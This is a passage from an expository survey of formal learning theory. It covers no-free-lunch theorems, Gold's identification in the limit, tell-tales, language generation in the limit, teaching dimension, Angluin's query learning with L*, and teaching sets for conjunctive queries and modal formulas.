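where |F| is the number of rules in the class. This holds for every target. The opposite method, which picks the rule with the most mistakes, comes equally close to the worst rule in F. Given the same class, then, there is a reason to prefer minimising mistakes to maximising them.

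This appears to conflict with Wolpert's theorem, under which the two methods do equally well on average. One difference is that the guarantee counts errors over all instances, while Wolpert counts only those outside the sample. This rarely matters in large problems. For example, with 40 yes/no attributes, uniform draws and fewer than a million examples, the two expected error rates differ by less than about one in a million. Sterkenburg and Grünwald reconcile the results by looking at the rules in the class F. When the targets come from a uniform distribution and the sample is large enough for the guarantee to be tight, every rule in F is wrong about half the time, so minimising mistakes has no advantage.

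Wolpert objects that such guarantees hold the target fixed and average over samples, although the learner knows the sample and not the target. He argues that one must assume a distribution over targets to get from such a guarantee to the expected error outside a particular sample. This disagreement is part of the long dispute between Bayesian and non-Bayesian statisticians over whether inference must start from a prior distribution.

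Sterkenburg and Grünwald concede that the choice of model still needs justification. They draw on Elliott Sober's criticism of David Hume, who held that all induction rests on one assumption, the uniformity of nature. Sober replied that every induction needs some assumption, but not necessarily the same one. Such local assumptions are easier to examine, but defending each one may require another induction, with its own assumption to defend. Sterkenburg and Grünwald therefore conclude that fully justifying a learner's results leads back to Hume's original problem.

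Their guarantee also covers prediction but not recovery of the target rule. Suppose F contains both "large" and "matched", and the source produces only red objects. Both rules then have an error rate of zero, so picking either satisfies the guarantee, even though at most one is the target.

### Real problems are not a uniform draw

Another reply is that real labels look nothing like a uniform draw. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity, and the Role of Inductive Biases* (Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues, 2023) makes this case using *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest program in a fixed language that produces a given output. Most sequences of labels have no program much shorter than the sequence. If we draw a string of zero-one labels uniformly, the chance that a program at least ten bits shorter than the string produces it is at most 1 in 512.

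Goldblum and colleagues trained neural networks to classify real data and used the networks' predictions to compress the labels. A label to which a network assigns high probability takes few bits to record, and the total also includes the bits needed to describe the network. For most of the tables of data they tried, and for two standard image collections, the total was far smaller than the number of bits needed to list the labels directly. For the images, they could reject the hypothesis that the labels were uniformly random with extremely high confidence.

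Goldblum and colleagues also found that one bias can suit very different problems. They trained networks designed for photographs on data about subjects such as airline delays, arranged as the pixels of an image. The networks performed well, although the data had no spatial structure. They therefore recommend allowing a wide range of rules with a mild preference for simple ones, instead of imposing hard restrictions. In one test, they fitted high-degree polynomials with a penalty that grew with the degree of each term. This did at least as well as a low-degree polynomial when data were scarce, and at least as well as a high-degree one without the penalty when data were plentiful.

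The source of a neural network's bias is less clear. Sterkenburg and Grünwald note that large networks can represent almost any continuous function, so limits on what they can express are too weak to explain their success. They emphasise the training procedure, which tends to find simple solutions among the many that fit. Goldblum and colleagues put more weight on the network's design, citing work in which networks generalised well without the usual training method. In their own experiment, the early language model GPT-2 favoured simple, repetitive sequences even before training, when its weights were random. This suggests that some of the preference comes from the design, but training may also contribute.

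Goldblum and colleagues agree that learning is impossible on random labels, and prove a no-free-lunch theorem of their own. With high probability, no classifier of limited size does appreciably better than guessing on a large enough set of random labels. Wolpert, responding to an earlier argument based on short programs, says that the argument merely replaces the uniform distribution with another assumption. The compression results provide evidence for that assumption, but the evidence comes from problems people have already studied, and extending it to the next problem also requires induction.

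Knowing that the target rule has structure is not enough either, because other rules that fit the examples may also have structure. With the eight objects in order from 000 to 111, "large" produces the labels 00110011 and "matched" produces 11000011. Both patterns are regular, and both rules fit all four red objects.

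## When do examples pin down the target in the long run?

A label for any object that is not red would distinguish "large" from "matched". When there are infinitely many instances, a learner never has all the labels. But if every instance eventually appears, each wrong rule will conflict with some example. Gold asked in 1967 when this is enough for a learner to settle on the target.

### Gold's model

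Gold's learner receives one example at a time, without end, and makes a guess after each. The examples come in one of two forms:

- A *text* lists the members of the target and nothing else. They can come in any order, with repetitions, but none is left out.
- An *informant* lists every instance with its correct label.

The learner *identifies* the target *in the limit* if, after finitely many examples, it guesses a correct rule and never changes that guess. It identifies a class if it does this for every concept in the class, whatever the order of the examples.

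Shafer (2021), in *Language Identification in the Limit*, illustrates the model with a text for an unknown set of whole numbers.

| Example | 6 | 18 | 60 | 14 | 1002 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guess | only 6 | multiples of 6 | multiples of 6 | even numbers | even numbers |

A learner can identify the target without knowing that it has done so. If it guesses "even numbers", nobody tells it whether that is right, and the next example could be 7. A well-chosen finite sample can sometimes rule out every concept but one, but in *Learning Indexed Families of Recursive Languages from Positive Data*, Lange, Zeugmann and Zilles (2007) point out that in general no program can determine whether a learner has reached its final guess.

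The definition is only interesting for classes of concepts, because any single concept is learnable on its own. A learner that ignores its examples and always guesses "even numbers", for instance, identifies the even numbers. Johnson (2004), in *Gold's Theorem and Cognitive Science*, found that several cognitive scientists had missed this. Some had suggested, for example, that relative clauses could make a language unlearnable in Gold's sense.

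### Guessing the first concept that fits

A class is *listable* if we can arrange its concepts in a list C₁, C₂, C₃, … so that a program can decide, for any n and any instance x, whether Cₙ contains x. For example, the sets "multiples of n" form a listable class. The concepts that first-order formulas define on finite worlds also form one, because we can list the formulas by length and a program can check any formula on any object.

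Gold proved that a learner with an informant can identify every listable class. After each example, it guesses the first concept in the list that is consistent with all the labels so far. The proof takes three steps:

1. Let Cₖ be the first concept in the list that equals the target. It agrees with every label, so the learner never moves past it.
2. Each of the concepts before Cₖ differs from the target on at least one instance. The informant eventually lists that instance with the target's label, which eliminates the concept for good.
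3. There are only k − 1 such concepts. After finitely many examples they have all gone, and the learner guesses Cₖ from then on.

Suppose the target is "multiples of 6" and the list runs through the multiples of 1, of 2, of 3 and so on.

| Example | 6 positive | 12 positive | 9 negative | 10 negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First concept that fits | multiples of 1 | multiples of 1 | multiples of 2 | multiples of 6 |

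The theorem sets no limit on how long this takes. The informant could list a million multiples of 6 before reaching 9, and all that time the learner would guess "multiples of 1", which covers every number.

In this class, the four examples leave only one concept, so the learner could work out that it had finished. It could never do so with first-order formulas, because infinitely many non-equivalent formulas fit any finite sample. Even so, if some formula expresses the target and the informant lists every object of every finite world, the learner eventually settles on a correct formula. If no formula expresses the target, as with "the world contains an even number of objects", the learner changes its guess forever, because it would keep a formula only if that formula agreed with every label, and none does.

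The order of the list acts as a preference bias. It determines what the learner guesses at each stage and how long the learner takes, but the learner eventually reaches the target with any order.

### Why positive examples are not enough

A text will eventually refute any guess that leaves out part of the target. For example, a text for Wason's rule, "three numbers in increasing order", must eventually include 1, 2, 10, which refutes "increasing intervals of two". But a text never refutes a guess that contains the whole target and more, because every example fits it.

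A learner could always guess exactly the set of examples it has seen so far. This identifies every finite set, because the guess is right once all the members have appeared, and it doesn't change after that. On an infinite set, the same learner keeps changing its guess forever. Gold proved that no learner can identify from text every set in a class that contains all finite sets and at least one infinite set.

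To prove this, let L = {a₁, a₂, a₃, …} be an infinite set, and suppose that some learner identifies L and every finite set. We can build a text that defeats it:

1. Show the learner a₁ over and over. Continued forever, this would be a text for {a₁}, so at some point the learner must guess {a₁}.
2. Then switch to a₂ and repeat that. Continued forever, the whole sequence would be a text for {a₁, a₂}, so at some point the learner must guess {a₁, a₂}.
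3. Switch to a₃ until the learner guesses {a₁, a₂, a₃}, and carry on in the same way.

The finished sequence contains every member of L and nothing else, so it is a text for L. But the learner has made infinitely many different guesses and never settled, which contradicts the assumption that it identifies L.

The regular languages are the sets of strings that a machine with finitely many states can recognise. They include all finite languages and many infinite ones, so the class is not identifiable from text. Neither is any class that contains it, such as the context-free languages often used to describe grammar.

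Johnson stresses that the theorem covers every possible learner. The proof makes no assumption about how the learner chooses its guesses, so no bias, strategy or kind of memory helps. This answers some psychologists who had dismissed the theorem on the grounds that Gold's learner, unlike a child, was unbiased or tested every possible grammar. Johnson also shows that a class is unidentifiable if it contains an endless chain of languages, each strictly inside the next, along with their union. The difficulty does not come from the number of languages or their complexity. If no two languages in a class share a sentence, the first example reveals the target, even if the class is infinite.

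Negative examples remove the obstacle because they can show that a guess is too broad. A learner with an informant can begin by guessing L. If the target is {a₁, a₂}, the informant will eventually label a₃ negative, and the learner can give up L. The construction in the proof also fails, because an informant for {a₁} must eventually label a₂ negative, and then it can't be continued as an informant for {a₁, a₂}.

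### Tell-tales

A *tell-tale* for a concept L is a finite set T of members of L such that no concept in the class both contains T and is a proper subset of L. Once a learner has seen all of T, it can guess L without risking that the target is a smaller concept inside L. Angluin proved in 1980 that a listable class is identifiable from text if and only if every concept in it has a tell-tale and a program can print the tell-tale's members, given the concept's place in a suitable list. The program need not indicate when it has printed the last member.

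This condition holds for the class of sets that each contain all but one of the whole numbers. None of these sets lies inside another, so any single member of a set serves as its tell-tale. The learner can guess that the missing number is the smallest one it has not yet seen. If 4 is missing, then 1, 2 and 3 eventually appear, and the guess stays at 4 from then on.

If we add the set of all whole numbers to this class, the class no longer meets the condition and becomes unidentifiable. For any finite set T of whole numbers and any number n outside T, the set of all numbers except n contains T and is strictly smaller than the set of all numbers. So the set of all numbers has no tell-tale.

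When the condition holds, the learner guesses the first concept in the list that contains every example so far and whose tell-tale members printed so far by the program have all appeared in the text. Any wrong concept listed before the target is eventually ruled out. If its tell-tale includes something outside the target, that member never appears in the text. If its tell-tale lies inside the target, the target can't be a proper subset of the concept, so some member of the target lies outside the concept and will eventually appear.

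Tell-tales are also necessary. Shafer's proof uses an idea from a 1975 paper by Lenore and Manuel Blum. If a learner identifies L, there must be some finite sequence of members of L after which no further members of L change its guess. Otherwise we could keep inserting examples that change the guess, building a text for L on which the learner never settles. The members of that sequence form a tell-tale. If a proper subset of L in the class contained them all, a text for that subset could begin with the same sequence, and the learner would keep guessing L.

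### The cost of fitting every example

Wiehagen and Zeugmann (1994) show in *Ignoring Data May be the Only Way to Learn Efficiently* that even the seemingly minimal requirement that every guess be consistent with the sample so far can make a learning problem unsolvable or slow learning down.

The loss of learning power occurs with computable functions. The learner sees the values f(0), f(1), f(2), … in turn and has to name a program that computes f. Suppose all programs are numbered, and take the class of functions that have a last value of 2 or more, where that value is the number of a program that computes the function itself. A learner that always guesses the program numbered by the latest value of 2 or more identifies every function in this class, although its early guesses may contradict values it has already seen.

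No learner whose guesses always fit the data can do the same. Any finite sequence of values is the start of some function in the class, so such a learner must be able to fit every sequence. A standard theorem on self-referring programs lets us construct a function f whose first value is the number of its own program and whose later values are all 0 or 1. At each step, the learner's guess after seeing a 0 must differ from its guess after seeing a 1, since no program gives both values in the same place. At least one of these two guesses therefore differs from the current one, and we choose the next value of f to force a change. Then f belongs to the class, but the learner never settles on a guess.

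No program can decide in general whether another program fits the data, because the other program may never halt. Listable classes avoid this problem because a program can decide whether an example belongs to any given concept in the list. With an informant, a learner that always guesses the first listed concept that fits the data is consistent and identifies any concept in the class.

Even in a listable class, consistency can cost time. Wiehagen and Zeugmann's example uses *patterns*, which are strings of letters and variables such as a*xx*b. A pattern generates every string that results from replacing its variables with non-empty strings, using the same replacement wherever a variable recurs. Thus a*xx*b generates aaab, abbb and ababab. For an informant in any order, Wiehagen and Zeugmann prove three things:

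- some learner identifies all pattern languages and is always consistent;
- no consistent learner that guesses patterns can compute each guess in time polynomial in the length of the data so far, unless P = NP;
- an inconsistent learner can.

A consistent learner must find a pattern that generates all the given positive strings and none of the negative ones, which is NP-hard. Even deciding whether a pattern generates a particular string is NP-complete. A polynomial-time algorithm for either problem would imply P = NP, meaning that every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve, which most computer scientists doubt.

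The fast learner, which Lange and Wiehagen published in 1991, ignores negative examples and any string longer than its current guess. A shorter positive string replaces the guess. If a positive string has the same length as the guess, the learner compares them letter by letter and puts variables where they differ, using the same variable wherever the same difference recurs.

| Positive example | Guess | Fits all examples so far? |
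|---|---|---|
| aaab | aaab | yes |
| ababab | aaab | no, it misses ababab |
| abbb | a*xx*b | yes |

The shortest strings of a pattern language contain enough information to determine the pattern, so the learner eventually reaches the right one.

The result depends on how the examples are presented and which class is being learned. If the informant lists strings in lexicographic order, the same learner is both fast and consistent. For texts, Wiehagen and Zeugmann only conjectured that requiring consistency has this effect. In classes where a program can test membership in polynomial time, any polynomial-time learner can be converted into a consistent one that still runs in polynomial time and identifies at least as much.

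A time limit on each guess is also a weak measure of speed, because a slow learner can meet it by repeating old guesses while it works on the next one. The learner still reaches the target, but later. Wiehagen and Zeugmann acknowledge this trick but argue that the pattern learner is different because its updates are simple and it avoids the hard membership tests.

### Settling for less than one final rule

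*Behaviourally correct* learning, one of several relaxations of Gold's criterion for success, requires every guess to be correct from some point on but lets the learner switch between equivalent rules forever. This enlarges the set of classes learnable from text. Lange and colleagues report that the existence of tell-tales is then sufficient, even if no program can print them. With an informant, the relaxation doesn't help with listable classes, because a learner can already settle on one rule. It doesn't help with Gold's unidentifiable class either, because the learner in that proof makes infinitely many guesses that are wrong, not just differently worded.

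In *A Characterization of List Language Identification in the Limit*, Charikar, Pabbaraju and Tewari (2025) let the learner make k guesses at a time and require that, from some point on, at least one is always correct. They prove that k guesses suffice exactly when the class is a union of k classes that are each identifiable with a single guess. Two guesses are therefore enough for Gold's class, which contains every finite set and one infinite set: the learner always guesses the infinite set and the set of examples seen so far.

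Two guesses also suffice for the class containing the set of all whole numbers and every set that lacks just one of them. If we add all the sets that lack two numbers, the learner needs three guesses, and for some classes no fixed number of guesses is enough. A learner with two guesses eventually has the target on its list, but it may never find out which of the two guesses is correct.

Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2024) dropped the requirement to name the target. In their setting, called *generation in the limit*, the learner sees a text and must produce a new instance after each example. It succeeds if, from some point on, every instance it produces belongs to the target and has not yet appeared in the text. They proved that this is possible for every countable class of infinite languages, including the classes that are not identifiable.

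Producing new members of the target can be much easier than identifying it. Suppose the target is either the set of all whole numbers or that set with one number missing. No learner can always identify the target from positive examples alone. But a learner that always produces a number larger than any it has seen or produced before makes at most one mistake, because it can produce the missing number at most once.

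In the general case, Kleinberg and Mullainathan's algorithm builds a list of candidate languages, each contained in the one before, and the list eventually includes the target. Every candidate after the target contains only members of the target. The learner can therefore avoid errors by choosing members of a candidate far down the list, but it may then miss much of the target.

Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas (2024), in *On the Limits of Language Generation*, prove that this loss of breadth is hard to avoid. They consider generators whose possible outputs a program can decide, including any that build their output one token at a time, as large language models do. If a class is not identifiable from text, no such generator can eventually cover all the unseen members of the target without also producing strings outside it. Allowing the generator to miss finitely many members doesn't help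 if its set of possible outputs must eventually stop changing. With negative examples as well as positive ones, full coverage is possible for every countable class.

### Pairs with different labels

*Contrastive Identification and Generation in the Limit* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) keeps Gold's criterion of success but gives the learner less informative data. Each example is a pair of instances, one positive and one negative, and the learner is not told which is which. Every member of the target appears in some pair.

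The pairs {a₁, b₁}, {a₂, b₂}, … are valid for both of the disjoint infinite sets {a₁, a₂, …} and {b₁, b₂, …}, so a learner given these pairs cannot tell which set is the target, although a single positive example would be enough. For concepts that are neither empty nor all-inclusive, Li and colleagues prove that a countable class is identifiable from pairs if and only if it meets two conditions. The class must be identifiable from text, and any two of its concepts must overlap and together cover all instances, unless one contains the other.

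In return, pairs can protect better against errors. The sets that lack exactly one whole number are again an example. If a text may contain one wrong example, the full list 1, 2, 3, … is a possible text for every set in the class, so identification fails. But every correct pair contains the missing number, so the learner can count, for each number, how many pairs don't contain it, and guess the number with the lowest count. Only wrong pairs add to the missing number's count, whereas the count for any other number grows without limit. This works for any finite number of wrong pairs, even if the learner doesn't know how many there are.

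### Examples drawn at random

In Gold's model, a revealing example can appear arbitrarily late in a text or informant, which seems too pessimistic for ordinary learning. Shafer discusses children who say "goed" and later stop, although adults rarely correct them. He suggests they notice that "goed" hardly ever occurs while "go" is common. Gold's model does not support this inference, because even a correct string can be absent from a text for an arbitrarily long time.

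Angluin showed in 1988 that drawing positive examples at random does not make any more classes exactly identifiable. If a learner never sees the number 4, then 4 may be missing from the target or merely very rare, and a learner that doesn't know the sampling distribution can't rule out the second explanation. Kalavasis and colleagues strengthened Angluin's result by showing that if a class is not identifiable from positive examples, then for every learner there is some target and distribution for which the probability of a wrong guess does not fall to zero. If the class is identifiable, a learner can make this probability fall almost exponentially with the number of examples. Random examples are more useful to a learner that needs only approximate success.

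With random labelled examples, Kalavasis and colleagues prove that an exponential rate is achievable for every countable class, and that no faster rate is possible except in trivial cases. We can derive such a rate for listable classes from Gold's method of guessing the first concept that fits. Suppose that each example is an independent draw, that every instance has a positive probability, and that the target first appears at place k in the list. For each earlier concept, there is some probability that a single draw refutes it. Let p be the smallest of these k − 1 probabilities. The learner can be wrong after n examples only if at least one earlier concept has survived, so

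P(wrong guess after n examples) ≤ (k − 1)(1 − p)ⁿ

The bound shrinks exponentially with the number of examples, but p can be very small, which makes it shrink slowly. If a rule is wrong only on an object with a one-in-a-thousand chance of being drawn, like 001 in the eight-object example, it will usually fit 100 examples, but it has only about one chance in 22,000 of fitting 10,000. The learner can't use the bound to decide when to stop, because k depends on the target, p depends on both the target and the sampling distribution, and the learner knows neither the target nor the distribution.

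## How many well-chosen examples single out one rule?

A learner given random examples may need thousands of draws before it sees the one rare object that a wrong rule misclassifies. A teacher who knows the intended rule can show that object immediately. Goldman and Kearns (1992), in *On the Complexity of Teaching*, asked how few examples such a teacher needs to single out the rule.

A *teaching set* for a concept is a set of labelled examples that only that concept, out of all those in the hypothesis class, fits. The definition assumes only that the learner's rule fits the examples. Goldman and Kearns chose it to prevent collusion. Otherwise a teacher and a learner could agree that showing 101 first means the target is "red", whatever the label.

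The *teaching dimension* of a class is the size of the smallest teaching set for the concept that needs the most examples.

### Three examples or eight for the same rule

With the usual eight objects, written as digits for red, large and round, three examples single out "red" among the conjunctions. Objects 111 and 100 are positive, and 011 is negative. The positive objects share only redness, so only "red" and the conjunction with no conditions cover both. The negative example rules out the second. Candidate elimination needed four examples to reach "red" earlier because those examples weren't chosen to single it out.

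Two examples are never enough to single out one rule. Without a negative example, the conjunction with no conditions fits. With only one positive example, the full description of that object fits, and with no positive examples, the empty concept fits.

Goldman and Kearns extend this to conjunctions with r conditions on n attributes. The teacher shows two positive objects that differ in every attribute the rule does not fix, then r negative objects that each break exactly one condition. This takes r + 2 examples, or n + 1 if the rule fixes every attribute, because then only one object is positive.

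Fewer than r negative examples cannot single out a target with r conditions. Each negative example fails at least one of the target's conditions. If we keep only one such condition per example and join them with "and", the result is shorter than the target but still excludes all the negative examples and covers all the positive ones, so it fits too.

| Conjunctions | How many | Smallest teaching set | Example |
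|---|---|---|---|
| No conditions | 1 | 2 | 111 and 000 positive |
| One condition | 6 | 3 | "red": 111 and 100 positive, 011 negative |
| Two conditions | 12 | 4 | "red and round": 111 and 101 positive, 011 and 110 negative |
| Three conditions | 8 | 4 | "red, large and round": 111 positive, 011, 101 and 110 negative |
| The empty concept | 1 | 8 | all eight objects negative |

Irrelevant attributes don't increase the number of examples a teacher needs. With 100 attributes there are 2¹⁰⁰ possible objects, but a teacher can still single out a conjunction of two conditions with four examples.

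If the learner allows all 256 concepts, "red" needs eight examples instead of three, because any unlabelled object leaves two concepts that fit the labels and differ only on that object. *Modal Fragments* (2026) makes the same point about logical formulas over n yes/no attributes. Labels for all 2ⁿ combinations always determine the formula up to equivalence, but fewer may be enough if the language has fewer connectives.

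A concept that people find hard can still be easy to teach if the learner has a suitable class of concepts to choose from. Suppose objects have three attributes, and the learner knows that the target contains the objects with an odd number of certain attributes, but not which attributes count. There are eight such concepts, one for each subset of the attributes, and the labels of 100, 010 and 001 always identify the target. One of the eight is the concept that students in the study by Nosofsky and colleagues found hardest.

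### Teaching that nothing is positive

The last row of the table is an instance of the standard hard case, a class that contains the empty concept and, for each of N objects, the concept that covers only that object. To teach the empty concept, the teacher must show every object as negative, because each negative example rules out only one single-object concept. No class of N + 1 concepts can be harder, since N examples are always enough to rule out the N alternatives one by one.

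Each single-object concept, by contrast, needs only one positive example, so removing the empty concept lowers the teaching dimension from N to 1. Goldman and Kearns prove that whenever a class has the largest possible teaching dimension for its size, removing some single concept lowers it to 1. They consider it a weakness of their model that concepts that seem easy to teach can need so many examples. This happens because the teacher must succeed with every learner that fits the examples, including one that sees only negatives and guesses a concept containing a single unseen object.

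Finding the smallest teaching set can also be hard. Each example rules out some of the wrong concepts, and the teacher wants the fewest examples that together rule out all of them. This is the set-cover problem, which is NP-hard. A teacher who always picks the example that rules out the most remaining wrong concepts uses at most a logarithmic factor more examples than the minimum.

### Learning by asking

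A learner without a teacher to choose its examples may be able to choose them itself. Angluin (1988), in *Queries and Concept Learning*, studied several kinds of question, of which two became standard:

- A *membership query* names an instance and asks whether it belongs to the target.
- An *equivalence query* proposes a rule and asks whether it is correct. If it is not, the answer includes a *counterexample*, an instance that the rule misclassifies. The learner has no say in which one.

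Two lower bounds apply to the number of membership queries a learner needs in the worst case. The first is log₂ N, where N is the number of possible concepts, because k yes/no answers can turn out in at most 2ᵏ ways and the learner must be able to end at any of the N concepts. For the 28 conjunctions, log₂ 28 is about 4.8, so the learner needs at least five queries. The second bound is the teaching dimension. When the learner can be certain of the target, the answers it has received form a teaching set, because otherwise another concept would still fit.

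A learner comes close to the counting bound if it can always find a question that splits the version space roughly in half. Suppose the target is "t or more" for some t from 1 to 1,024, and the instances are the numbers from 1 to 1,024. Asking about 512 leaves 512 candidates whatever the answer, and asking about the middle of the remaining range halves them again, so ten questions are enough. If the target is instead a single number from 1 to 1,024, each "no" rules out only one candidate, and the learner may need 1,023 questions.

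| Hypothesis class | Concepts | Lower bound from counting | Teaching dimension | Membership queries, worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "t or more" | 1,024 | 10 | 2 | 10 |
| A single number | 1,024 | 10 | 1 | 1,023 |
| Conjunctions of three attributes | 28 | 5 | 8 | 8 |
| Every concept on eight objects | 256 | 8 | 8 | 8 |

A teacher can single out "t or more" with at most two examples, t as a positive and t − 1 as a negative. The learner needs ten because it has to search for t.

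A single equivalence query can solve the single-number problem if the learner may propose a set outside the class. The learner proposes the empty set, and the only possible counterexample is the target number. If the learner has to propose single numbers, the counterexample to "only 7" can be 7 itself, which rules out no other number. Angluin shows that the learner may then need 1,023 queries, even if it can mix both kinds of query.

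Proposing the empty set is a case of *majority vote*, in which the learner proposes the set of instances that more than half of the remaining concepts include. Any counterexample rules out at least half of those concepts, so the learner needs at most log₂ N counterexamples for a class of N concepts. However, the learner must be able to propose any set, and Angluin notes that keeping an explicit list of the remaining concepts is infeasible in most domains.

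For conjunctions, Find-S computes the majority vote without a list. The learner proposes its current rule each time, drops the conditions that the counterexample fails, and now finds out when to stop. If the target is "red", a possible course is:

| Proposal | Answer |
|---|---|
| nothing | no, 111 is positive |
| red, large and round | no, 110 is positive |
| red and large | no, 101 is positive |
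| red | yes |

With n attributes, the first counterexample leaves n conditions and each later one removes at least one more, so the learner sees at most n + 1 counterexamples, or 101 for 100 attributes. With membership queries alone, the learner could have to ask about all 2¹⁰⁰ objects, because the target might be the empty concept.

In practice, it is hard to find someone who can answer the queries. Angluin doubts that a human expert can reliably confirm a general rule, and suggests checking the rule against random labelled examples instead, which gives only approximate success. Membership queries are also difficult because a program learning to recognise tumours would have to produce realistic artificial X-rays for someone to label.

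In program synthesis, a verifier can answer equivalence queries by checking a candidate program against a specification. Jha and Seshia give the teaching dimension as a lower bound on the number of counterexamples this method needs for an arbitrary program in a finite class. The bound applies when a general-purpose solver may return any program that fits the examples so far, because in the worst case it proposes the right program only after counterexamples have ruled out every other. A learner that orders its proposals well can need fewer. With three attributes, the conjunction learner above never needs more than four counterexamples, although the teaching dimension is eight.

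### Learning an automaton by asking

A finite automaton reads a string one letter at a time, moves between finitely many states, and accepts or rejects the string depending on the state it stops in. In 1987 Angluin published an algorithm, L*, that learns any automaton's language from membership and equivalence queries. Fisman reports in *Inferring Regular Languages and ω-Languages* that L* has many uses in designing and verifying systems.

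L* uses endings to tell states apart. If adding the same ending to two strings produces one string in the language and one outside it, the two original strings must lead to different states. L* keeps a table with strings as rows and endings as columns, and fills each cell by querying whether the string followed by that ending belongs to the language. Rows with different entries represent different states.

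Suppose the target is the set of strings of a's and b's that contain "aa". L* begins with the empty string and the single letters, none of which is in the target, so all rows look the same. It proposes a one-state automaton that rejects everything, and receives the counterexample aa. It then adds a and aa to its main rows, along with their one-letter extensions.

The rows for the empty string and for a are still identical, but appending a to each string gives a, which is outside the target, and aa, which is inside. The two strings must therefore lead to different states, so L* adds the column "a" to separate them.

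| String | With nothing added | With a added |
|---|---|---|
| (empty) | no | no |
| a | no | yes |
| aa | yes | yes |
| b | no | no |
| ab | no | no |
| aaa | yes | yes |
| aab | yes | yes |

The first three rows are the three states. The other four show where each further letter leads. For example, the row for ab matches the row for the empty string, so reading b after a leads back to the start. If one of these rows had matched none of the states, L* would have made it a new state. Here the table is complete, and the automaton it describes is correct. L* has used 11 membership queries and one counterexample.

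If the smallest automaton for the target has n states, L* makes at most n − 1 wrong proposals, because each counterexample reveals at least one new state. The lecture slides *Learning with queries* work through a larger case with four states.

L* needs both membership and equivalence queries to be fast. Suppose the target contains only one string, ten letters long, over a two-letter alphabet. With membership queries alone, a learner that knows the length may still have to try 1,023 strings. In its first equivalence query, L* proposes that the target contains no strings, and it receives the string as a counterexample.

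### Samples that suit a particular learner

No finite sample is a teaching set for an automaton if the learner allows automata of any size. Reversing the label of a string longer than any in the sample gives a new language that differs from the target by only that string. Some automaton therefore still recognises the new language, and it fits the sample equally well.

A weaker requirement can still be met. *Characterizing LTL Formulas by Examples* (ten Cate, Fisman and colleagues, 2026) defines a *characteristic sample* for a concept and a particular learner. Given this sample, the learner returns the concept, and it still does so if we add any number of correctly labelled examples.

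The 11 strings that L* queried are a characteristic sample for a learner that always returns the smallest automaton that fits. The table shows that the empty string, a and aa must lead to three different states, so no automaton with fewer than three states fits. In a three-state automaton, b, ab, aaa and aab must each lead to one of those states, and the table rules out all but one choice for each, which fixes the whole automaton. A learner with another preference could return an automaton for "contains aa, or is bbbbb", which needs more states but also fits all 11 strings.

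In general, a characteristic sample for an automaton need only grow polynomially with the number of states. Finding the smallest automaton consistent with an arbitrary sample is NP-hard, but faster algorithms that merge states step by step also have characteristic samples.

Every listable class has characteristic samples for the learner that guesses the first concept in the list that fits the examples. *Positive Characteristic Sets for Relational Pattern Languages* (2025) constructs such a sample by including, for each different concept listed before the target, one example that it and the target classify differently. As with texts, this can fail if all the examples must be positive.

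A teaching set is a characteristic sample for every learner that always picks a rule fitting the examples, but a characteristic sample need not be a teaching set. The difference is large for linear temporal logic (LTL), which engineers use to specify how a system should behave over time. Ten Cate and colleagues show that every LTL formula has a characteristic sample made of finite sequences of events, but that teaching sets exist only in very restricted parts of the language. A characteristic sample therefore allows recovery only with the right learner. Someone who sees only the sample and a rule that fits it cannot tell whether that rule is the target.

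### Examples that are whole worlds

When the examples are worlds, as in Batzoglou's benchmark, and the learner allows every first-order formula, no formula has a teaching set. For any formula and any set of labelled objects, another formula agrees with it on those objects but differs on one that looks like none of them. Logicians have therefore looked for weaker languages in which teaching sets, which they call *unique characterisations*, exist.

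In *Conjunctive Queries*, ten Cate and Dalmau (2020) showed that a conjunctive query, a formula built from "there is" and "and", has a finite teaching set among all conjunctive queries exactly when it is equivalent to a *c-acyclic* one. The definition of c-acyclic uses a graph with a dot for each variable and each condition in the query. A line joins each condition to every variable in it, with two lines if the variable occurs twice. The query is c-acyclic if every closed loop in the graph passes through a free variable, meaning one not bound by "there is".

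"x points to a red object" is c-acyclic because its drawing has no loops. "x lies on a round trip of three arrows" is also c-acyclic, because the loop passes through x. "Some object points to itself" is not c-acyclic, because its loop does not pass through x.

Three small worlds are enough to teach "x is red and large":

| World | Labelled object | Other object | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | red and large | none | positive |
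| 2 | red | red and large | negative |
| 3 | large | red and large | negative |

World 1 contains exactly what the target query requires, so every query that fits it is equivalent to the target or more general. The negative worlds exclude the more general ones. The second object excludes queries such as "x is red, and something is both red and large", which is true of the labelled object in world 2. Ten Cate and Dalmau call such a set of negative worlds a *frontier*. They show how to construct one in polynomial time for c-acyclic queries with a fixed number of free variables.

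The query "some object points to itself" has no finite frontier. The query "there are n objects, not necessarily different, each of which points to all the others" is true whenever some object points to itself, since that object can serve as all n. In a world where nothing points to itself, the n objects must all be different, so the query is false if the world has fewer than n objects. Given any finite set of examples, we can choose n larger than the number of objects in any negative world. This second query then fits all the labels, although it is not equivalent to the target.

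Frontiers also help a learner that can ask whether a given world is a positive example. It starts with a positive world and asks about each member of that world's frontier. If one is positive, the learner moves to it and repeats the process. If all are negative, the current world describes the target. Ten Cate and Dalmau use this idea in a polynomial-time algorithm that learns any c-acyclic query from membership queries alone. For conjunctive queries in general, membership queries alone are not always enough, however many the learner asks, but a learner that can also ask equivalence queries can learn them in polynomial time.

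The other queries can have finite teaching sets if we restrict the alternatives. For example, every query has one if the learner considers only queries that we can draw without crossing lines. However, the known construction is impractical because no fixed tower of exponentials bounds its running time.

*Modal logic* can also express "for every", but only about the objects that the current object points to. Both "everything x points to is red" and "x points to a red object" are modal formulas. Ten Cate and Koudijs (2023), in *Characterising Modal Formulas with Examples*, prove that in the full modal language, no formula has a finite teaching set. Their proof uses the formula "the longest path of arrows from x has exactly n steps", which is false in every world with fewer than n objects. If n is larger than the number of objects in any of the teacher's examples, this formula is false in all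 of them, so the examples cannot distinguish the target from a rule that makes an exception for objects where the formula is true.

Without negation and the constants "true" and "false", the language can no longer express such exceptions, and every formula has a finite teaching set. This smaller language still contains both formulas about red objects, so a finite set of worlds can single out either one. Adding back even one of the constants leaves some formulas without a finite teaching set. With "true", for example, the language can express that x points to something without giving that thing any property.

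### Infinite examples and patterns

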